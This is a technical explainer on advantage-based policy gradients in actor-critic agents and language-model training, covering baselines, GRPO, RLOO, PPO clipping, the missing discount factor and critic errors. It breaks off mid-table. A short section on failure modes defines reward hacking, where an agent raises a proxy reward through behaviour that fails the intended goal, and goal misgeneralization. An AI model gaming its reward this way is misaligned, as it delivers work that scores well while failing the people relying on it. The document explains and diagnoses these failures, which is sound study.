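# Advantage-based policy gradients in actor-critic agents, and how critic errors and proxy rewards mislead the policy

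## Actor, critic, reward and intended goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the results. An actor-critic agent is a reinforcement-learning program with two parts that both learn. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. The gap between the critic's prediction and the result determines which actions become more likely. Researchers first built actor-critic agents in the early 1980s for control problems, and developers now also use them to train language models.

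Reward gives a learner less information than supervised learning does, where every example comes with its correct answer. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, calls reward evaluative feedback because it measures how good the behaviour was but not what the learner should have done instead. The learner therefore has to try alternatives. It also has to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit for a late result, and the critic is one way to address this temporal credit assignment problem.

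### The basic quantities

The state sₜ is the situation at step t. For a commuter driving home, it includes the car's location, the time and the traffic report. The action aₜ is what the driver does in that state, such as taking the motorway or the back road. The reward rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ) is the number that follows the action, here minus the minutes that the next stretch of road takes, so a faster drive gets a higher reward. The policy, or actor, is a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the driver takes the motorway at one junction on 70% of evenings and the back road on the other 30%, then π(motorway | junction) = 0.7.

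The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If a step is a month and γ = 0.9, then £100 due in two months counts as 0.9² × 100 = £81 today. *On Policy Gradients* (Kämmerer, 2019) gives two reasons for discounting. Discounting reflects the idea that later actions matter less, and it keeps the sum of rewards finite even when the task never ends. A drive home ends, so γ can be 1. If the reward for each stretch is minus the minutes it takes, two stretches of 12 and 8 minutes give a return of −20.

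Traffic varies, so the same choice gives different returns on different evenings. The true value of a state is the average return from that state when the agent follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance might do. The value of an action fixes the first choice and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

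If the rest of the drive takes 20 minutes on average by motorway and 30 by the back road, Q^π is −20 for the motorway and −30 for the back road. The value of the junction is the average of these, weighted by how often the driver takes each road, so V^π = 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × (−30) = −23.

The advantage is the difference between the two values:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage is +3 for the motorway and −7 for the back road. The motorway is 10 minutes faster than the back road, but its advantage is only 3 because the driver's average already includes the motorway on most evenings. If the driver always took the motorway, its advantage would be zero, although it would still be the better road. Advantage compares an action with the policy's current behaviour, so it changes when that behaviour changes.

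### One training cycle

V^π is unknown in a realistic task, so the critic V̂ learns to estimate it. One training cycle, again with γ = 1, runs as follows.

1. The actor acts. At the junction, where the critic's estimate is −23, it picks the motorway.
2. A reward arrives. The stretch to the motorway exit takes 12 minutes, so r = −12.
3. The agent compares the result with the prediction. The critic's estimate at the exit is −6, which puts the whole drive at −12 − 6 = −18. That is 5 minutes better than the −23 it had predicted, and this difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error.
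4. The critic adjusts. It moves its estimate for the junction part of the way toward −18. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new estimate is −22.5.
5. The actor adjusts. The difference was positive, so the motorway becomes more probable at that junction, by an amount that the policy-gradient formula sets. A negative difference would have made it less probable.

The single drive in this example gave an advantage estimate of +5, although the true advantage was +3, because traffic was light by chance. The critic's estimate of −23 was already correct, so the update made it slightly less accurate. Small steps over many drives average out such luck, which is why these methods need a great deal of experience.

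In the version that Barto describes, the actor and the critic both learn from the difference between the result and the prediction, so neither changes when the two match. Their learning rules are almost identical, except that the actor's rule applies only to the action the agent took.

He also considers a harder case, in which a monkey reaches for a morsel of food, picks it up and tastes it, and reward comes only at the end. Suppose the reward is 1 at the taste and 0 before it, and the critic's estimates all start at 0. Until the first success, every difference is zero and nothing improves. The first success strengthens only the last action and raises the critic's estimate for the situation just before the taste. On the next success, the step leading into that situation produces a positive difference although no food has arrived yet, so the action before the last one is strengthened too.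 With further successes, the signal moves back toward the start of the sequence. The critic turns one late reward into feedback at every step, but from the second success on, the actor learns partly from predictions, and wrong predictions can mislead it.

### Where the design came from

In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) had a program balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing on the cart's base. The program had two units, an "associative search element" that served as the actor and an "adaptive critic element" that gave the critic its name. Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* that the only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. Because the mistake that caused the failure could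 have come many pushes earlier, the critic element used the signal to learn a moment-to-moment evaluation, and the search element learned from that evaluation.

Barto, Sutton and Watkins trace the idea of learning one prediction from a later one to the checkers program that Arthur Samuel published in 1959. The other root was Harry Klopf's speculation that neurons behave like hedonists, each working to gain pleasure and avoid pain. Barto's project at the University of Massachusetts was meant to find out whether this was worth pursuing. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls it as "kind of a crazy idea", since most people then treated neurons as logic gates.

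Authors differ over what counts as a critic. Kämmerer applies the word to any estimated value function that helps to update a policy. Sutton and Barto, in a passage from their 2018 textbook quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, reserve it for an estimate that the agent uses for bootstrapping, that is, in place of rewards that have yet to arrive. By that definition, a value estimate that the agent only subtracts from the complete return is a baseline. They make this distinction because only bootstrapping makes the result of learning depend, even in the long run, on how good the estimate is.

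### On-policy and off-policy learning

An agent learns on-policy when its data come from the policy it is updating, and off-policy when the data come from another policy, such as an older version of its own or a human demonstrator's.

The difference matters because V^π depends on the policy. Suppose the commuter now takes the motorway on 90% of evenings. The value of the junction rises to 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−30) = −21. A critic that still estimates −23 has an error of e(s) = V̂(s) − V^π(s) = −2, although the roads have not changed and the estimate was exact for the old policy. Every improvement in the actor leaves the critic and the stored journeys a little out of date. Policy-gradient methods, which include actor-critic training, tend to need fresh on-policy data for this reason, and Kämmerer calls the resulting need for many samples their biggest weakness.

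The usual correction for old data is importance sampling, which multiplies each sample by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. A motorway journey from the 70% period counts 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 times, and a back-road journey counts 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 times. The reweighted average of the old journeys is −21, the correct value for the new policy.

### A language model as a policy

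A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), the state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token. The model already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so it needs no separate policy network.

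In the standard formulation, which *Hista and Numca* (2026) also adopts, the discount factor is 1 and the reward is 0 after every token except the last, when the finished response receives a single score. The score may come from a reward model, a network that developers usually train on human preferences, or from a verifier, a program or grader that marks the answer right or wrong. Scoring each token separately would be more informative, but *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) points out that such scores are often difficult, costly or even infeasible to define in tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

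If a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V^π of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Suppose that probability is 0.6, and the model then writes a minus sign where it needed a plus, which lowers the probability to 0.2. No reward arrives between the two states, so Q^π for that token equals the value of the text that includes it, 0.2, and the advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. An accurate critic could therefore locate the error, while a final reward of 0 shows only that there was an error somewhere in the solution.

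Such a critic is hard to train because, as Han and Hu note, it would have to learn a value for every partial text. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) and its variants avoid this task by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each response's score with the group's mean. The mean serves as the baseline in place of a learned critic, so a language model trained this way has an actor but no critic.

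Training of this kind is also typically off-policy, even when developers would prefer otherwise. Han and Hu give two causes. Developers commonly generate text with one software engine and update the model with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. In systems that generate and train at the same time, the text may also come from a version of the model that is several updates old. Importance sampling can correct for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for the response's tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens is only 1% more probable under the new policy, the response gets a weight of about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). A few such responses can outweigh the rest of the batch. Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids these extreme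 weights, but it corrects only the choice of token in each state, and the states still come from the old policy.

### Four things that are easily confused

The designers of a coding assistant in training want it to write working software, which is the intended goal. The reward is 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The critic predicts this reward and might estimate 0.8 for a half-written program. The goal that the policy's behaviour appears to serve is distinct from these three, and an observer has to infer it from what the assistant does. As long as every program that passes the tests also works, the observer cannot tell whether the behaviour serves working software or passing tests.

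The reward and the critic's estimate are the easiest pair to confuse, partly because of the vocabulary. In Barto's diagram of the agent, a box labelled "critic" contains both a fixed part that assigns the reward and an adaptive part that learns to predict it. In language-model training, the reward model and the critic may both be neural networks that turn a text into a number. But the reward model determines what counts as success, while the critic only forecasts it, though the forecast affects what the actor learns. A learned reward model still does not define what the designers want. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) warns that naively optimizing the reward model's score can lead to degenerate text.

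A different failure can occur at each link:

- From intended goal to reward: the agent can raise a proxy reward, one that only stands in for the goal, through behaviour that fails or harms the goal, which is reward hacking.
- From reward to critic's estimate: the critic can predict the return wrongly, so that the actor strengthens an action that was in fact worse than its average.
- From critic's estimate to policy: where training tells the policy to maximise the critic's output, the policy can drift toward whichever actions the critic overrates most.
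- From reward to apparent goal: even after training on a correct reward, the policy can competently pursue a wrong goal in new situations, which is goal misgeneralization.

Different measurements expose these failures. High reward for work that people judge to be poor suggests that the reward is wrong. Value estimates well above the returns the agent later collects suggest that the critic is wrong, and if the gap widens during training, the policy may be exploiting the critic's errors. Goal misgeneralization may not show up in either comparison during training, because the reward is correct and the agent earns it. It appears only in situations where the intended goal and the learned goal require different actions.

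## How the advantage changes the policy

When the commuter's drive took 5 minutes less than the critic had predicted, the probability of choosing the motorway increased. The policy gradient theorem determines the size of the increase. It applies to any policy π_θ whose probabilities depend smoothly on adjustable numbers, called the parameters θ. In a language model, these are the network's weights.

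### From the return to the update

A trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions, such as a whole drive or a whole response, and R(τ) is its return. With γ = 1, R(τ) is the plain sum of the rewards. Training aims to raise the average return over all the trajectories that the policy might produce:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)] = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ)

Here p_θ(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the policy. The gradient ∇J(θ) gives the rate at which J changes with each parameter, so a small step along it increases J. The update is θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where the learning rate α sets the size of the step.

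Differentiating the sum directly gives ∇J = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇p_θ(τ), which has one term for every possible trajectory. An agent cannot estimate this sum by acting, because acting produces averages weighted by p_θ(τ), and the sum is not in that form. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, follow the standard way round the problem. The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

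∇J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)]

The gradient is now an average over trajectories, and the agent can estimate it from the trajectories it produces.

The probability of a trajectory is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting state and then, for every step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on θ. The other terms have a gradient of zero, which leaves

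∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

The commuter therefore needs no model of the traffic in order to improve.

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE, the algorithm that uses this formula, in 1992. The agent runs its current policy and records the actions and the return. For each action it computes the score, ∇log π_θ(a | s), which is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. It multiplies each score by the return, averages over the runs and updates the parameters once. It then discards the data, because the formula holds only for trajectories from the current policy.

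REINFORCE multiplies every score by the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the action. If the commuter sat in a 40-minute jam before reaching the junction, those 40 minutes count against whichever road comes next. Removing them does not change the average update. The proof uses the fact that the score averages to zero in every state:

Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) = ∇ Σ_a π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

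The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. When the agent is about to act, the earlier rewards are a fixed number C, so their contribution averages C × 0 = 0. What remains is the return from step t onward, which researchers call the reward-to-go:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

The average of Gₜ for a given state and action is Q^π(s, a), so Q^π can replace Gₜ. Richard Sutton and colleagues published the policy gradient theorem in that form in 1999.

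### Baselines and the advantage

By the same proof, the agent can subtract any number b(s) from the return, as long as it does not depend on the action. Given the state, b(s) is fixed, so its contribution to the update averages b(s) × 0 = 0. But if the commuter subtracted a different number for each route, −20 from motorway returns and −30 from back-road returns, the difference would average zero for both routes and the policy would learn nothing.

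The junction example shows what a baseline does change. Suppose a single parameter θ controls the choice, with π(motorway) = 1/(1 + e^−θ) = 0.7. The score is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the motorway and −0.7 for the back road. Assume each drive takes exactly its average time, 20 minutes by the motorway and 30 by the back road. A positive number in the table makes the motorway more probable.

| Baseline | Motorway sample (70% of evenings) | Back-road sample (30%) | Average | Standard deviation |
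|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 × 0.3 = −6.0 | −30 × −0.7 = +21.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| −40 | +20 × 0.3 = +6.0 | +10 × −0.7 = −7.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| −23, the true value | +3 × 0.3 = +0.9 | −7 × −0.7 = +4.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The average update is the same in all three rows, but the noise differs. Without a baseline, a drive on the motorway makes the motorway less probable because all the returns are negative. The agent improves only because the rarer back-road samples push harder the other way. With a baseline of −23, both samples push in the right direction. A critic that serves only as a baseline can be wrong by 17 minutes, as in the second row, without changing the expected update.

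Subtracting V^π(s) turns the weight on each score into an estimate of the advantage, because the average of Gₜ − V^π(s) for a given state and action is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s, a). The theorem then becomes

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ A^π(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

A baseline other than the true value V^π can give less noise. In this example, a baseline of −27 would give exactly 2.1 from either road. But a critic can learn V^π by predicting returns, and subtracting it removes whatever all the actions in a state have in common, leaving only the comparison between them.

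### What the sign of one sample does

Suppose the agent updates on a single action a with estimated advantage Â. The parameters move by αÂ∇log π_θ(a | s), and for a small step the log-probability of that action changes by approximately

αÂ ‖∇log π_θ(a | s)‖²

Because the squared length of the score cannot be negative, a sample taken alone makes its action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With a learning rate of 0.1, a motorway drive with an advantage of +3 raises the probability of choosing the motorway from 70% to about 71.9%. If the critic had estimated the junction's value at −17 instead of −23, the same drive would have had an advantage of −3, and the probability would have fallen to about 68.1%. Back-road drives would then have had advantages of −13 instead of −7, which would compensate for this on average, but only if the commuter tried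 the back road often enough.

Samples in a batch also affect one another. For example, suppose a policy picks action A 30% of the time, B 30% and C 40%, with a separate adjustable score (a logit) for each. A batch contains A once, with an advantage of +1, and B once, with an advantage of +10. After a step with a learning rate of 0.01, B rises to 32.2% and A falls to 29.4%, even though A's advantage was positive. Because probabilities add up to 1, raising B lowers A, and here B's sample lowers A more than A's own sample raises it. In a neural network, states share parameters, so an update for one state also changes the policy in others.

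### Comparing responses within a group

GRPO's group mean is one of several baselines that can take the place of a critic. Let a language model write n responses to the same prompt, with rewards R₁ to Rₙ. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

The model samples the responses independently, so the other responses' rewards do not depend on response i, and the baseline proof applies.

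The plain group mean R̄ includes the response's own reward, so the advantage Rᵢ − R̄ is exactly (n − 1)/n times the leave-one-out advantage. If one of eight responses is right, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and 0.875 with the group mean. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives that the expected gradient with the group mean is likewise (n − 1)/n times the gradient of the pass rate. A slightly larger learning rate cancels the difference.

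GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

Every token of response i receives this same number. The group mean estimates the value of the prompt but not of a partial answer, so when one wrong minus sign makes a solution fail, the correct steps before it get the same negative advantage as the error. In exchange, developers save the memory a critic would use. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they often sample far more responses per prompt with GRPO because the advantage depends entirely on comparison within the group.

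Subtracting the group mean also keeps GRPO from directly changing the logits of responses that the model did not sample. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simplified policy that has a separate logit for each possible response. A response's logit changes by the learning rate times (Âᵢ − Cπᵢ), where πᵢ is the response's probability and C is the sum of the group's advantages. For an unsampled response, only −Cπᵢ remains, and this is zero because GRPO's advantages add up to zero. A correct solution that the model has not yet tried can therefore gain probability only through parameters that it shares with the sampled responses.

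To test whether this matters, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with the advantages of correct responses cut to a tenth. This makes C negative and raises the logits of unsampled responses. The model did better than one trained with ordinary GRPO when given many attempts at each problem, but the change could make training unstable.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

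Take two responses with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. Their mean is 0.505. Their population standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by n rather than n − 1, is 0.005. The advantages are

(0.50 − 0.505)/0.005 = −1 and (0.51 − 0.505)/0.005 = +1

When advantages are computed by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and +1, because their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Two rewards that differ by only 0.01 also give −1 and +1, so they produce as strong an update as complete failure and complete success. If the 0.01 difference is noise in a reward model's score, the update is just as strong, but its direction is arbitrary.

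Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes in its description of GRPO. The constant mainly prevents division by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages in this example would still be about −0.98 and +0.98.

With a verifier that gives only 0 or 1, trivial differences of this kind cannot occur, but dividing by the standard deviation still changes how much each prompt counts. If a fraction p of the responses is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. Very easy and very hard questions therefore get more weight than they would without the division, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The table gives the sizes for groups of eight, where the total weight is the sum of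 the absolute values of the advantages in a group.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer, undivided | Same, divided | Total weight, undivided | Same, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 | 1.75 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.38 | 1.75 | 5.29 |

Yu and colleagues prove that the total weight of a group under GRPO is 2n√(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of answers and p is the fraction that are right, so evenly split groups still get the most weight. Dividing by the standard deviation raises the weight of a 7–1 group from 44% to 66% of that of a 4–4 group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes nearly decided groups as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of a single right answer among seven wrong ones, which has an advantage of 2.65 instead of 1, but not of the group as a whole.

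The division changes the objective. Without it, the expected update follows the gradient of the average pass rate. With it, and with large groups, the update follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on a prompt, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Both functions increase with p, so the division does not reverse the direction of the update for any one prompt. But it gives a small gain in the pass rate near 1% about five times as much weight as the same gain near 50%. Groups whose responses are all right or all wrong have advantages of zero, so they add nothing to the policy gradient with or without the division. Another variant, DAPO, leaves them out of the batch.

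The extra weight on hard questions helps on some tests but not others. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues shifted GRPO's weights further toward hard questions in one run and toward easy ones in another. The run favouring hard questions did best on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, while the run favouring easy ones was slightly ahead on two easier benchmarks when the model had one attempt per problem. Many reinforcement-learning programs instead normalise advantages over the whole batch, which divides every advantage by the same number and leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged.

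### The length of the response

GRPO also divides each token's weight by the length of the response, because it averages the objective over the response's tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. The long answer is corrected less per token, so training drifts toward long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

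Liu and colleagues remove both divisions in a variant they call Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Its advantage is Rᵢ − R̄, and it divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response's own length. They compared it with GRPO by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the improvement had slowed. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, while accuracy was about the same.

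The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, grew steadily longer during training, and many readers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length division may explain part of the growth. Their comparison removes both divisions at once, so it does not measure their separate effects, but only the length division treats long and short responses differently. They also found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula does not contain it.

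### How PPO limits the step

REINFORCE takes one step per batch and then needs new data. PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes several steps on the same batch, so after the first step the data are off-policy. It corrects for this with the importance-sampling ratio of each action's new probability to its old one:

ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Maximising ρÂ without a limit could move the policy very far on the strength of one batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore introduced a clipped objective:

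L = min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

The clip function replaces any ratio ρ outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit, so with ε = 0.2 the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. At the start of each batch ρ is 1, and the gradient of L is Â∇log π_θ(a | s), the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping has no effect until updates to the policy move ρ outside the range.

| Ratio ρ | Â | Unclipped term | Clipped term | L | Effect of the gradient |
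|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Makes the action less probable |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Makes the action more probable |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

At a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +1, the action has already become more than 20% more probable, so PPO clips L to 1.2. Small changes to θ don't change this value, so the sample has no further effect. With an advantage of −1 at the same ratio, the action has become more probable when, according to the estimate, it should have become less probable. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the gradient continues to push the probability down.

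A ratio can still leave the range, reaching 1.3 for example, because a single step was too large or because updates for other samples moved the shared parameters. An older method, trust region policy optimization, limits the change in the policy with an explicit constraint, but *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as highly inefficient because it has to solve a constrained optimization problem at every update. PPO's clipping approximates that constraint with much less computation. GRPO keeps the ratio and the clipping and changes only the advantage.

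How much an action's probability may change also depends on how probable the action was. An action with probability 0.01 reaches the upper ratio limit of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.012, but an action with probability 0.90 never reaches that limit, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11.

Clipping limits the size of a step but cannot correct its direction, because the formula uses Â as given. Suppose an action's true advantage is −1, but the estimate is +1. PPO then makes the action more probable until the ratio ρ is about 1.2. If the ratio has fallen to 0.7, which was the right direction, PPO pushes it back up. The next batch starts from the new policy, with ρ at 1 again, so a persistent error accumulates. If the estimate stays wrong for five batches, an action's probability can rise from 0.10 to about 0.10 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.25. Clipping slows this rise, which leaves time for later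 data to change the estimate.

### The missing discount factor

With γ below 1, the derivation gains a factor that most implementations leave out. Counting steps from 0, the discounted rewards from step t onward add up to γᵗGₜ, so the gradient of the discounted return is

∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A^π(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)]

The factor γᵗ reduces the weight of states that the agent reaches late. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500, so the agent would learn almost nothing about the later part of a long task. Common implementations omit this factor and give every state full weight, but still discount rewards inside the advantage.

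In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All eight leave out the factor γᵗ. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms mentions the omission, and two state a gradient formula that is false without the factor. Shen and colleagues also omit it. They define the objective with discounted rewards, but their reward-to-go formula has no γᵗ, which is correct only when γ = 1.

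The simplified update might still have been the exact gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas prove that in general it is not the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions in a first state. One leads to a second state and the other ends the episode. In the second state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Let p₁ be the probability of going on, p₂ the probability of then choosing the rewarded action, and θ₁ and θ₂ the separate parameters that control them. With p′ for the derivative of a probability with respect to its own parameter, the update without γᵗ has two components:

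F₁ = γ p₁′ p₂ and F₂ = p₁ p₂′

The correct gradient has a factor of γ in both components. If F₁ and F₂ were the slopes of one smooth function, differentiating F₁ with respect to θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating F₂ with respect to θ₁, because the order of differentiation does not matter. The results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1.

An update can work well without being a gradient, so Nota and Thomas also examine which policy this one leads to. In a second example, one parameter sets the probability p of action 1 in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, action 1 earns +1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second state, action 1 earns −2 and leads to +100 later, while action 2 earns +2 and leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best whether the agent counts only the first reward or all of them.

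The update without γᵗ adds 2p(1 − p) from the first state and −4p(1 − p) from the second, so it always moves the policy toward action 2. The policy approaches the lowest possible return, whether measured by the first reward (−1) or the total (−99). The correct factor, γᵗ, would have given the second state zero weight, and the agent would have learned action 1. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) attributes such failures to the fact that, without γᵗ, the update reflects how the policy changes the value of states but not how it changes which states the agent visits.

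These examples are constructed, and the theorem covers only the average update under the current policy with exact values, which is a narrower case than most training runs. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas stress that the theorem does not rule out a gradient for objectives like PPO's, which hold one batch of data fixed. They also note that methods without the factor have remained effective, and that nobody has fully explained why. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) partly explains it by bounding the simplified update's bias relative to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is often what designers care about. The bias is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1.

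Language models usually use a γ of 1, so γᵗ is 1 at every token and the problem disappears. Shen and colleagues report that some implementations nevertheless keep γ slightly below 1 in generalized advantage estimation, the usual way to compute PPO's advantages from a critic, because doing so reduces noise in long responses.

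## How the critic learns, and how its errors reach the policy

In PPO and other actor-critic methods, the advantage estimate depends on a critic that learns to predict returns while the policy is still changing.

### Two targets for the critic

Training a critic is a regression problem. Each state the agent visits gets a target number, and the update changes the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference (V̂(s) − target)². The main choice is what to use as the target.

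The Monte Carlo target is the return the agent went on to collect, Gₜ. The TD target is the next reward plus the critic's discounted estimate of the next state, r + γV̂(s′). In the commuter's drive, with γ = 1, the critic's estimate was −23 at the junction and −6 at the motorway exit, and the stretch between them took 12 minutes. If the rest of the drive takes 7 minutes, the Monte Carlo target for the junction is −12 − 7 = −19, which is known only when the commuter gets home. The TD target is −12 − 6 = −18, which is known at the exit. If the critic moves its junction estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is −22.6 with the Monte Carlo target and −22.5 with the TD target.

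The Monte Carlo target is correct on average, because V^π is by definition the average return, but the traffic on every stretch adds noise to it. Only the first stretch adds noise to the TD target, but this target also includes any error in the critic's estimate for the exit. If the rest of the drive takes 6 minutes on average and the critic estimates the exit's value at −3, every TD target from a motorway drive is 3 minutes too high, and averaging over more drives does not remove this error.

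TD learning can still reach the right values because true values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = E[r + γV^π(s′) | s]

If the critic's estimate is V̂ = V^π + e, where e is its error, the average TD target for state s differs from V^π(s) by γE[e(s′) | s]. With γ = 0.9, estimates that are off by at most 10 therefore give average targets that are off by at most 9. Repeated updates of every state reduce the largest possible error to 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on. With γ = 1, this bound does not shrink, and accuracy has to spread backward from the end of the episode, where the value is exactly 0. This argument applies when the policy is fixed and each state has its own estimate. A neural network shares parameters between states, so correcting one estimate can make another worse.

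Because the TD target contains V̂, changing the critic's parameters also changes the target. Implementations ignore this dependence and hold the target fixed during the update, which gives a semi-gradient. Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, explain that the exact gradient would require double sampling, meaning two independent next states from the same state and action. A commuter who makes each drive once observes only one next state.

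### The TD error as an estimate of the advantage

The TD error, δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s), is the TD target minus the current estimate. It also serves as an advantage estimate for the actor. If the critic is exact, averaging over what can happen after action a gives

E[δ | s, a] = E[r + γV^π(s′) | s, a] − V^π(s) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = A^π(s, a)

The commuter takes 14 minutes on average to reach the exit, so the average TD error for the motorway is −14 − 6 + 23 = +3, which is the true advantage.

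Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, state that the TD error gives a biased policy gradient for any critic other than the exact one. That is slightly too strict, because some critic errors cancel. Substituting V̂ = V^π + e into the TD error shows which ones:

E[δ | s, a] = A^π(s, a) + γE[e(s′) | s, a] − e(s)

The term −e(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the expected update. The term γE[e(s′) | s, a] can mislead the policy because different actions lead to different next states, where the critic's errors may differ.

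### An error that reverses the update

Suppose an agent starts in state s and chooses between a left room and a right room. It gets no reward for entering. It then receives a reward that averages 4 in the left room and 5 in the right, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 3.6 and going right is worth 4.5. Under a policy that picks each with probability 0.5, V^π(s) = 4.05, and the true advantages are −0.45 for left and +0.45 for right.

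Now let the critic rate the left room at 6 and everything else correctly. The TD errors become

- left: 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4.05 = 1.35
- right: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.05 = 0.45

If each action has its own logit, the score for the left logit is +0.5 when the agent goes left and −0.5 when it goes right. The expected gradient on the left logit is therefore

0.5 × 1.35 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 × (−0.5) = +0.225

With the true advantages it would be −0.225, so the policy shifts toward the worse room as fast as it should shift away from it. The table lists some other errors.

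| V̂(s) | Left room | Right room | TD error, left | TD error, right | Expected gradient on left logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
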